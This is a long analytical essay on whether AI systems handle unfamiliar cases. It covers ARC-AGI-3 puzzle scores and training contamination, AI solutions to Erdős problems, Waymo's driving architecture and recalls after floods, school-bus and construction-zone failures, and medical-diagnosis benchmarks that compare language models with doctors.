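A high score on new games is less impressive if the developer has trained the model on thousands of similar ones. This probably happened with the two earlier ARC tests, in which a player had to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When ARC Prize tested a Gemini 3 model, the grids contained only numbers and the prompt did not mention the test, but the model's reasoning referred to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. It had evidently learned from ARC material. A developer can also generate millions of such puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful attempts.

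The format of ARC-AGI-3 had been public for months before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra appeared. On Witness, a private test of interactive puzzles run by Guanghan Ning, Claude Opus 5 led its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 43.4, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and another developer's Kimi K3. In one game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. The Decoder reports that Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though he cannot tell from his test what training data Anthropic used.

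This is a reason to doubt that Opus 5's gains extend to all new combinations. It is weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra, a later model that the comparison did not include. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 also deliberately differ from the public ones, so a developer could prepare for the genre but not the particular rules. Human players had some preparation too, since most adults have played video games.

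*ARC-AGI-3* argues more broadly that reasoning models succeed only where they have broad knowledge of a subject and where a program can check their answers during training, while human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". The claim about models may well be right, and the later scores don't refute it, because a program can check whether a player has completed a level of a game. The claim about humans is too strong. Norman's trial with junior doctors suggested that missing knowledge causes most diagnostic errors, and people can't reason to a disease from mechanisms they have never learned.

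Other critics question how much the games can show about the real world. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that GPT-6 Astra's top score relied on a harness unavailable to its rivals. It also reports ARC Prize's own warning that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture an open-ended world. In these games, everything relevant is on the screen, a wrong move rarely matters much, and the player can experiment, whereas the doctor with the grey-faced patient could not try several treatments to see which one worked.

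Efficiency also depends on the measure used. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. The people in the study received about $130 per session and typically tried nine games in it, so they were paid less than $15 per game before small bonuses.

### Open problems in mathematics

If models could only retrieve what they had learned, they should fail at problems that nobody has solved. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand questions that have become a popular test for AI systems. A public website records which remain open.

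In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he did not know about. The label "open" on his website meant only that he had not seen a solution. Finding a published solution does not show that a system can solve an unfamiliar problem. A correct diagnosis of a rare disease is hard to interpret for the same reason if medical journals have described the disease.

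Later results are harder to explain as retrieval. In January 2026, AI systems produced a proof of Erdős problem 728, and a program that checks each logical step confirmed it. In July, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem from the 1970s about networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any one line is removed, then it contains a collection of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice.

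If OpenAI's claim is right, the simple version of the argument's conclusion is false. It predicts that AI systems will fail where experts succeed, but here a system succeeded where experts had failed for about fifty years. Yet the same model officially scored 7.8% on puzzles that members of the public can solve. Harder problems are therefore not always less familiar. A new research problem may involve concepts and methods that appear in thousands of papers, while the rules of an easy children's game may not appear anywhere.

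Mathematics also suits these systems in ways that other fields don't. A system can make many attempts and discard the failures, because a proof can be checked. The statement of a problem contains every relevant condition, whereas an expert with an unusual case may first have to discover which facts matter. Companies choose which successes to announce, so a list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate.

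### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who had argued that predicting text leads a network to a world model, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do, which he said was obvious. Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI to found another company, was trying to explain why models that score very well on difficult tests still make elementary mistakes at work. For example, a model asked to fix an error in a program may introduce a second error, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

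Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that models resemble the first, only more so. Developers choose training tasks partly with the public tests in mind, so a model can do well on those tests without acquiring the broader ability that the same results would indicate in a person.

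He claims that models need far more examples than people to learn the same thing, and that, once trained, they cope less well with cases unlike their examples. The comparison between a child's words and a model's trillions of tokens strongly supports the first claim. His argument depends on the second, and the results since he spoke are mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer moves than the median person, which few people would have predicted from the scores in March. But a person taking the test has played perhaps a few dozen video games, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many games, real or generated, its model had practised on.

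## Rare events in driverless cars

Driverless taxis meet unfamiliar situations that no benchmark designer chose. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-documented fleet. By the end of 2025, its cars had driven more than 170 million miles with nobody at the wheel. When Waymo recalls their software, it has to describe the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Some of these short descriptions show whether a car failed to detect something unusual or detected it but responded wrongly.

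### A fast component and a slow one

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a driving system with three main parts.

1. The sensor fusion encoder combines input from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It quickly produces a list of the objects around the car and a learned numerical description of the scene.
2. The driving VLM is a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then on its own driving data, and intends it for rare, novel and complicated scenes.
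3. The world decoder receives the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.

A separate validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it.

Waymo gives a burning vehicle as an example of where the VLM helps. The lane beside it may be empty, so a system that looked only for free space would drive past. The VLM can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

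Waymo calls this design "thinking fast and slow", borrowing psychologists' distinction between two types of thinking. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explains that the VLM gives the driving system "hints". The VLM is too slow to control the car and has a poor sense of space. At 40 miles per hour a car travels about 18 metres every second, so it can't wait two seconds for the VLM to assess something in its path. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gave the same reason for the fast component. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's head of onboard software said that single-network systems do not meet the company's safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since some of its rivals are building such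 systems.

The world decoder is a predictor, so if premise 4 means that these cars have no predictive world model, it is false. The VLM is the nearest thing they have to an expert's slower reasoning, but Waymo describes it as adding information to a driving decision. An expert who builds a model on demand also uses it to try out plans, and Waymo's posts don't describe the VLM doing this.

The three parts are trained together, so when the decoder makes a bad choice, the correction passes back to both of the other parts, as Understanding AI explains. The decoder therefore has to learn from examples how much weight to give a hint. If a kind of scene rarely appeared in training, the decoder had little chance to learn that the slow component is worth following there. De Neys raised a similar difficulty about people, whose fast thinking has to decide when slow thinking should start.

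The networks in the car are also smaller versions of networks that would take too long to run on board. Waymo trains the small networks to imitate the large ones and reports that they keep the large ones' superior performance. We expect any loss of performance to be greatest in rare scenes, because they contribute little to the average error that training reduces.

### Practising on imagined scenes

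In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Waymo also uses the term "world model" for the network behind its driving system. The simulator generates the camera images and lidar measurements that a car would receive in a given scene, and updates them as the simulated car moves. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so the simulator can generate things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

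Engineers can control the simulated car's actions, arrange the road and the other traffic, or describe the scene they want in words. By controlling the car's actions, they can take a real drive in which the car gave way and find out what would have happened if it had gone ahead. In a simple replay, the other cars would move as they did in the recording, even if the simulated car pulled out in front of them. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which other road users react. It trains the driving network by reinforcement learning, rewarding or penalising it for what happens.

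A network trained on simulated elephants can respond to a real one by recognising it. Elephants are still rare on the road, but they are no longer outside the network's training distribution. The Dreamer programs train on imagined sequences in much the same way and do no planning when they act. Training on simulated events is a sensible way to prepare, and a passenger has no reason to care whether the car recognised the elephant or worked out what to do. But this training doesn't give the car a way to work out what to do in a scene that nobody thought to simulate.

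The simulated scene also has to behave like the real one. A realistic picture of a police car weaving across a freeway would teach a network little unless the simulated police car blocked the driverless car when it tried to pass. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace the experience its cars gain by driving on their own.

One simulated scene in the February announcement was a flooded suburban cul-de-sac, with furniture floating in still water. In April a Waymo car drove into a real flood across a fast road. The announcement doesn't show that the driving network had trained on such scenes, and the two floods were different. Still, the two events show that a company can simulate a hazard before its cars can handle it reliably.

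### What the safety figures measure

*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives the company's safety figures up to December 2025. Waymo reports that its cars had 82%, 83% and 92% fewer crashes of three kinds than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities: those that set off an airbag, those that injured someone, and those that caused a serious injury or death. The 92% is presumably for the last kind, because Waymo elsewhere claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. By September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

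These are Waymo's own figures, and they compare its cars with a human average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. People also fail to report many minor crashes, so part of the human rate has to be estimated. Underreporting matters less for serious crashes, and only a very large bias could produce an apparent reduction of more than 80% if there were no real one.

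We can't conclude much about deaths from these figures. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, we would expect about two deaths in 170 million miles, and a fleet no safer than average would have a 13% chance of driving that far without any.

The figures count only crashes, which is a more important limit for premise 4. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything adds miles to the record but no crash. Most of the failures that led to Waymo's recent recalls were of this kind, so they barely show up in its safety figures.

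### Floods and school buses

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as a temporary remedy, used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

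The car in San Antonio detected the water, unlike the vision system in Cummings's example, which can't find a lane marking under snow. The car lacked either a good estimate of what the water would do to it or a rule that gave the danger enough weight.

Waymo's trouble with school buses had a different cause. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and pulls in the arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus but set off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the error to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, so after the release a waiting car sometimes calculated that it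 was blocking the bus and moved off to let it through.

So the error came from the part of the system that models other road users. The car predicted that the bus was trying to move and acted on that prediction. A car that had no such model and stayed still while the lights were flashing would have done better.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to this behaviour and said the behaviour had caused no collisions. It corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. NHTSA had opened an investigation after a media report of a Waymo car coming out of a side street and passing in front of a stopped bus. The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations it knew of came after the correction.

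The unusual part of these failures was the combination of a stopped school bus and a prediction that it was about to leave. School buses themselves are common, so the failures don't simply belong to the long tail of rare events.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo expanded its service to freeways in 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. One passenger told CBS News that his car had sped up despite the construction signs and police lights ahead (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

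In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because its software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first error could occur because a closed lane usually has no traffic, so a system that compares lanes by the risk of hitting another car may rate it the safest. A human driver would ask why the lane was empty, or would know that cones mean keep out.

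Waymo's remedy covered both possibilities. It improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones a higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also arranged to identify planned closures in advance and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. In these cases, people outside the car do part of the work of understanding an unusual scene.

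The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, but Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more followed on 9 November. The next day a Waymo car came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which police drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. Rivers reports that the car tried to overtake and briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked it.

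California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and the other for junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. Each recall seems to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem.

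The problem's return resembles the case of the Go program KataGo, which learned to defend against the attacks added to its training and then lost to slightly different ones. But the comparison is uncertain because the autumn incidents may have had other causes, and without the number of freeway miles driven before and after June, we can't tell whether the update reduced the rate of incidents.

### The officer who disappeared from view

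The recall for junctions followed a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand summary of Waymo's filing, gives the fullest account. Officers were directing traffic by hand, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

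Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal report from the same month, appears to describe the same crash. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 miles per hour in Austin, Texas, and nobody reported an injury. An officer had directed the other car into the junction, and the officers' plan depended on the Waymo car staying where it was.

One explanation is that the car kept no lasting record of the instruction. AutoSpies writes that the car "apparently forgot" what the officer had told it, though this is the website's own interpretation. A human driver understands that a signal to stop applies until the officer gives another one, even if a lorry comes between them. If the car acted only on what its sensors currently detected, it would have lost the instruction once they no longer detected the officer. Marcus defines a world model as a representation that persists and that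 the system can update, so this would be a clear gap in the car's world model.

However, the car must have some memory, since its sensor fusion encoder combines measurements over time. It may have stored the instruction and discarded it after a few seconds. Or it may have taken the officer's disappearance as a sign that he had finished directing traffic. That would be a bad inference from a world model rather than the lack of one.

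Faulty perception could explain part of the crash, because the car couldn't detect the other vehicle while it was behind the obstruction. But a driver who remembered the instruction would not have needed to see it. Faulty perception would explain more if the car had never interpreted the officer's signal and had stopped only for the crossing traffic. The federal report is consistent with this, because it says the car stopped and then went ahead "after cross traffic cleared". But Waymo says the car had followed an officer's directions, which is evidence against this explanation.

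A third possibility is that the car still had the instruction but gave more weight to the clear road ahead. The school-bus filing describes this kind of error, in which a car was correctly waiting and then something led it to go. The published accounts of the hand-signal filing don't show which explanation is right.

Waymo could test these explanations by simulating the junction and hiding the officer for different lengths of time. If the car set off as soon as the officer disappeared, it had probably not stored the instruction. If it always set off after the same delay, the instruction was probably expiring. If it waited until the junction cleared, the crossing traffic had mattered more than the officer. A stronger test would be to look for the instruction in the network's activity, change it and see whether the car's behaviour changed too, as researchers did with the discs in Othello.

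Waymo itself uses an officer's hand signals as an example of a scene that needs the slower VLM, so the crash happened in a kind of situation the company had prepared for. The crash also shows why interpreting a scene correctly may not be enough, since the car must retain that interpretation while the view changes. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

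### The same mistakes by human drivers

People make some of these errors very often. An association of American school-transport officials asks bus drivers to count illegal passes on a single day, and estimates that motorists illegally pass stopped buses around 40 million times in a school year. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so this is about one illegal pass for every 80,000 miles. We can't compare that rate with Waymo's 12 citations, because police ticket only a small fraction of the passes that bus drivers see. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing includes no figures.

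People also drive into floods. The US National Weather Service attributes more than half of flood drownings to vehicles driven into dangerous water. Many of those drivers must have seen the water and misjudged it, much as the car in San Antonio did.

The rolling roadblock is a better example of something people handle well. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting one soon after he moved to California, before he had heard of the practice. A police officer was swerving across the road with lights flashing. Hogan was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind because the officer probably didn't want anyone to pass. He thinks any other driver would do the same, which is plausible, though it is a guess based on one person's memory.

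Hogan's response fits premise 3, since he worked out what the officer wanted in a situation he had never encountered. But it took very little reasoning. Most drivers have learned to slow down for police lights, and that general habit would have been enough. A car might be able to do the same just by giving police vehicles the right priority, without a detailed model of what the officers are trying to do.

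### Safer on average and worse in some scenes

Most crashes happen in ordinary traffic, when someone is distracted, drunk, speeding or slow to react. A car that watches in every direction and never gets tired can prevent many of them. Rolling roadblocks and junctions where someone directs traffic by hand make up a tiny share of the miles driven, so a fleet could handle them much worse than people do and still have far fewer crashes overall. Waymo's record is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that the cars are worse than people in most unusual scenes, because nobody has compared the two in the same scenes.

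Cars in a fleet are also more likely than separate drivers to repeat one another's errors. If one person misreads a line of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly. Waymo's cars share their software, and seven of them entered closed lanes on the same day in May. A shared flaw can turn one odd road layout into a series of dangerous incidents. But a correction can also reach every car within days, whereas one driver's bad experience teaches other drivers very little.

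After both the flood and the autumn closures, Waymo first responded by keeping its cars out of the conditions they handled badly. An expert doctor does something similar when she refers a patient to a specialist. But she can recognize for herself that a case is beyond her, whereas Waymo's safety staff set the limits for the cars after the cars had driven into those conditions.

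## Rare and difficult cases in medical diagnosis

Doctors and AI systems can read the same X-ray or case notes, so medicine allows a more direct test of the argument's conclusion than driving does.

### What a trainee already knows

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The radiologist Charles Kahn, in *Explainable AI*, points out that trainees learn to recognise one from a few images, including a "fake out" in which the edge of a rib looks like the edge of a lung. A deep-learning system may need hundreds or thousands. Kahn thinks trainees learn faster because they already have a mental model, while AI systems "learn patterns without models". Trainees know what air, lungs and ribs are, so the idea of air outside the lung makes sense to them.

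Kahn offers no data, and counting images can't settle the question, because a trainee has also had about 25 years of practice at seeing. But if he is right, knowing about air and lungs should help most with forms of the condition that the trainee has never seen. When a patient is upright, the trapped air usually rises to the top of the chest. When the patient lies on his back, it rises to the front and often collects low down, near the diaphragm. A trainee who had seen only upright patients could work out where to look in one lying down.

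To test this, researchers could show the same few upright films to trainees, to people who know no anatomy and to an image classifier, then test them all on films of patients lying down. If knowledge of anatomy explains the trainees' success, they should do much better than the other two groups on the new films. The researchers would have to leave out films that show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out, because a classifier could learn to recognise the tube instead of the air. They should also include a general model that accepts both images and text. Its training text includes material about air and lungs, so Kahn's description may not apply to it.

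### Exam questions without the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could still answer familiar medical questions after the questions were changed. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The patient's symptoms stayed the same, so a model that reasoned from the symptoms should still have rejected the other options and answered correctly.

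All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 55 to 29. MedQA is public, so the models may have learned some of the original questions and their answers. That would explain part of the drop and support the suspicion that high exam scores exaggerate how well models reason.

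But the altered questions are also harder for someone who does reason, because she has to be sure that every option is wrong instead of just finding the best one. If there are three wrong options and she correctly rejects each one 90% of the time, she will reject all three only 73% of the time. The study did not test any doctors, so we don't know how much their scores would have fallen. Bedi and colleagues conclude that such models would be unreliable with novel patients, but the patients in these questions were no more unusual than before. The alteration changed the task, as base nine did for GPT-4's arithmetic.

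### How much a new fact should matter

A script concordance test is closer to what doctors do on a ward. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, adds a new fact, and asks how much the fact raises or lowers the likelihood of the diagnosis. If a doctor suspects appendicitis, learning that the patient had his appendix removed years ago lowers the likelihood almost to zero, while learning that he wears glasses shouldn't change it.

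The score on a script concordance test depends on agreement with a panel of experienced doctors. In the usual scheme, the panel's most popular answer earns one point, and other answers earn partial credit in proportion to how many members chose them. If 10 of 15 members say a fact doesn't change the likelihood of a diagnosis and 5 say it makes the diagnosis slightly less likely, the first answer earns 1 point and the second earns 0.5. Scores rise with experience. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 52 for students, 71 for doctors training in the field and 77 for specialists on a test about radiation treatment for cancer.

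In 2025 Liam McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to 10 language models and compared them with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully qualified) physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models equalled or beat students on several exams but did not match senior residents or attending physicians. Nine of the ten sets of questions had never been public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

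The models too often rated a new fact as greatly changing the likelihood, and they failed to identify facts that should have changed nothing. A doctor with a good mental model of an illness can tell that a fact is irrelevant because nothing in the model connects the two, so this result is better evidence for premise 4 than the altered exam questions are. However, the test measures agreement with a panel, so a model loses points if it is right and the panel is wrong.

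Training models to reason may have made the problem worse. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models, reports that the reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. But o3 is also a reasoning model and later took first place, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

### Three abilities that tests combine

A doctor with an unusual patient may need three different abilities.

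1. Recall. She remembers a rare disease that matches a description of the patient.
2. Perception. She sees the unusual finding, in the patient or in a scan, that belongs in the description.
3. Noticing a misfit. She realises that no disease she knows explains the case.

A written case mostly tests recall, because someone else has already examined the patient and picked out the findings worth mentioning. An image tests both perception and recall, because a reader who sees an odd shadow still has to know which disease causes it. Few tests measure whether anyone notices when something doesn't fit, because their designers choose cases with a known answer.

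### Recalling a rare disease from a description

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes case conferences, in which an expert works through a difficult case before learning the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 of these cases into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what the participant asks for. This tests more than recall, because participants must also work out what to ask. In the case of the grey-faced man, they would have to think of asking which drugs he had received.

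Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly. The reasoning model o3 diagnosed 78.6% correctly on its own. Microsoft also built an "orchestrator", a system in which one language model plays five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, another chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, much as Mamede's procedure requires. With o3, the orchestrator reached 85.5%. It could also match the accuracy of o3 alone while spending about $2,400 per case on tests and visits instead of $7,850.

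In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that the conditions were artificial. The 21 physicians had no textbooks and could not consult colleagues, and Medical Economics confirms that they worked alone. They were also generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to specialists. The 20% therefore measures what a generalist can do from memory, which is far less than what a hospital can do. A language model also answers from memory, but it has learned from far more medical writing than any doctor could read.

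The models may even have learned from these cases, since the journal published them between 2017 and 2025. Nori and colleagues held out the newest 56 cases while developing the orchestrator, partly because many were published after the models' training ended. But the 85.5% figure covers all 304 cases, and a new case can still involve a disease that older articles describe.

A 2026 study in *Science* included real emergency department patients, whose records are unlikely to have been in any training data. In a critique of the study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the physician allenlimd calls this part well designed. When the patients had just arrived, OpenAI's o1 got 67% of the diagnoses right, compared with 50% to 55% for two attending physicians. By admission, when more information was available, the difference was no longer statistically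 significant. In the study's other five experiments, the physicians' scores came from earlier publications, with different cases and different graders. In one of these, which used 143 published case conferences, o1 listed the right diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere on its list in 78%, epocrates reports.

The emergency results seem to conflict with another study from 2026, which tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 29 standard cases. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models did well with full information but were poor at listing possible diagnoses without it. Both findings can be true, because doctors also find early diagnosis hard, and a model can do it poorly but still better than they do.

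### Rare diseases and solved cases

DeepRare diagnoses only rare diseases, using language models combined with more than 40 medical tools and sources. In *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that it ranked the right disease first in 57% of cases when given only the patient's symptoms and signs. Global Genes describes a comparison with five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases and could use search engines. DeepRare's first answer was right in 64.4% of cases, and the physicians' in 54.6%. This comparison was fairer than Microsoft's, and the difference between the system and the physicians was much smaller.

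Some of DeepRare's success comes from finding similar patients. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepRare scored 39.5% on one public set of cases without its database of 67,795 solved cases, and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it. Retrieving a similar case is closer to recognition than to building a model, although it works well when a similar case exists.

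For their system, liteOdyssey, Nguyen and colleagues wrote down how experts diagnose rare diseases as a set of instructions, which they repeatedly revised after studying a model's mistakes on 50 cases. The instructions tell a language model to start from the patient's most specific features, build a case for and against each candidate disease, and search for recently described diseases if something remains unexplained. On 1,243 public cases, GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first 26.5% of the time from memory and 59.3% of the time with the instructions and a set of medical databases. The improvement was almost the same for diseases that had not been used in writing the instructions.

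The largest gain was for diseases that a major catalogue did not list. Many of these were probably too new or obscure for the model to have learned much about them. The model got 10.7% of them right from memory and 60.7% with liteOdyssey. Looking things up can make up for gaps in training, as it does for doctors. But these public cases came from the medical literature, so a search may sometimes lead to the article that described the disease.

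The system did far worse on 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose doctors could not find a diagnosis. Its first answer was right for 20.4% of them, compared with 16.7% for the language model alone. The researchers included only patients whom the network's doctors had eventually diagnosed, so these cases don't show how often the doctors succeed. Many of the patients had unusual symptoms or problems in several organs, and searching for a matching description helps less when a patient doesn't fit the usual one.

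*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) found that further training on example diagnoses improved models' performance on familiar kinds of patients but often worsened it on an unfamiliar group with rare diseases.

AI systems are now better at recalling diagnoses from a written case description than doctors working from memory, and probably somewhat better than experienced doctors with a search engine. No published study has compared them with specialists who had access to colleagues, books and the same AI tools, so we can't tell how much AI adds to a good hospital team.

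### Seeing an unusual finding

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested perception with 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each reader saw an image without the patient's history and had to give a single diagnosis. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. The best of five general AI models, GPT-5, scored 30%. The researchers kept the images private, and a reverse image search found no copies online, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

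The models often misread the images. One patient had a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, reported cysts in normal kidneys, and diagnosed a disease that causes such cysts. It also tended to diagnose common emergencies such as pneumonia when the image showed a rare malformation. More reasoning hardly helped, since a model can't reason its way to the right diagnosis from findings that aren't in the image. GPT-5 scored 25% at its lowest reasoning setting and 26% at its highest, which took six times as long.

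These failures don't fit the numbered argument well. The researchers chose "spot diagnoses", which a radiologist can make from one image, and two researchers had to have seen each case in the previous five years. The exam therefore mostly tested recognition, which AI systems are capable of according to premise 4.

The gap soon narrowed. In November 2025 the team tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 images. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that the model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's API. In 2026 the team released a second version of the test with 200 cases and tried 16 models on it. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists.

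Radiologists still do slightly better than general AI models at seeing and naming a difficult finding, at least when they know there is something to find. They miss more when doing routine screening, which these exams don't reproduce. A fair test would mix the same rare findings into an ordinary day's scans for both radiologists and the models.

### Noticing that a case fits nothing known

The second version of Radiology's Last Exam also let readers answer "I don't know" and asked them how confident they were. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. A reader who answers 100 cases with full confidence and gets 75 right scores 75 − 25, or 50% of the maximum. A reader who gets 60 right with full confidence and says "I don't know" for the other 40 scores 60%.

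By this measure, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The models differed a good deal in how they handled uncertain cases, so The Decoder's conclusion that they "still lack any sense of their own limits" is too strong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at passing such cases to a human, while many of the models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

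Other studies suggest that a model's stated confidence gives poor warning of errors and unusual cases. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits in which models that interpret medical images gave an average confidence of 0.82 to 0.97 when they were wrong. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developers tested their radiology model on a very unusual image, Wilhelm Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand. The model's confidence fell to 0.76, from a little over 0.80 on ordinary cases. It answered correctly, and a single image can't establish much, but a hospital would find it hard to use such a small drop as an alarm.

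Results for the newest models are harder to interpret. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* scores models on whether they avoid unsafe diagnoses and refer patients who need urgent attention. Claude Opus 5.5 came first of 20 models with 73.5, and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.8. But AI models wrote the reference answers, and the developers set aside cases that turned out to be harder than the ones they kept. The benchmark could therefore miss the cases that AI systems get wrong.

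Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a system can notice a misfit. A radiologist may say "I don't know" because she can't decide between two common diseases. To notice a misfit, she would have to rule out all the known diseases, and the usual tests give no credit for that. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) points out that DeepRare ranks diseases from a fixed list of 3,134. It therefore names a disease even if the patient's isn't on the list. Bedi's altered questions did reward participants for rejecting every option, but they offered only a few options, and no doctors answered them.

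We don't know whether doctors or AI systems are better at noticing that a case matches no known disease. Researchers could test this with patients who became ill before anyone had described their disease. They would mix these patients' early records with ordinary ones and show them to doctors who had never heard of the disease. They would give the same records to a model whose training ended before the first description appeared, and block any later articles from its searches. Few such patients exist, and it can take years to establish that someone's illness was new.
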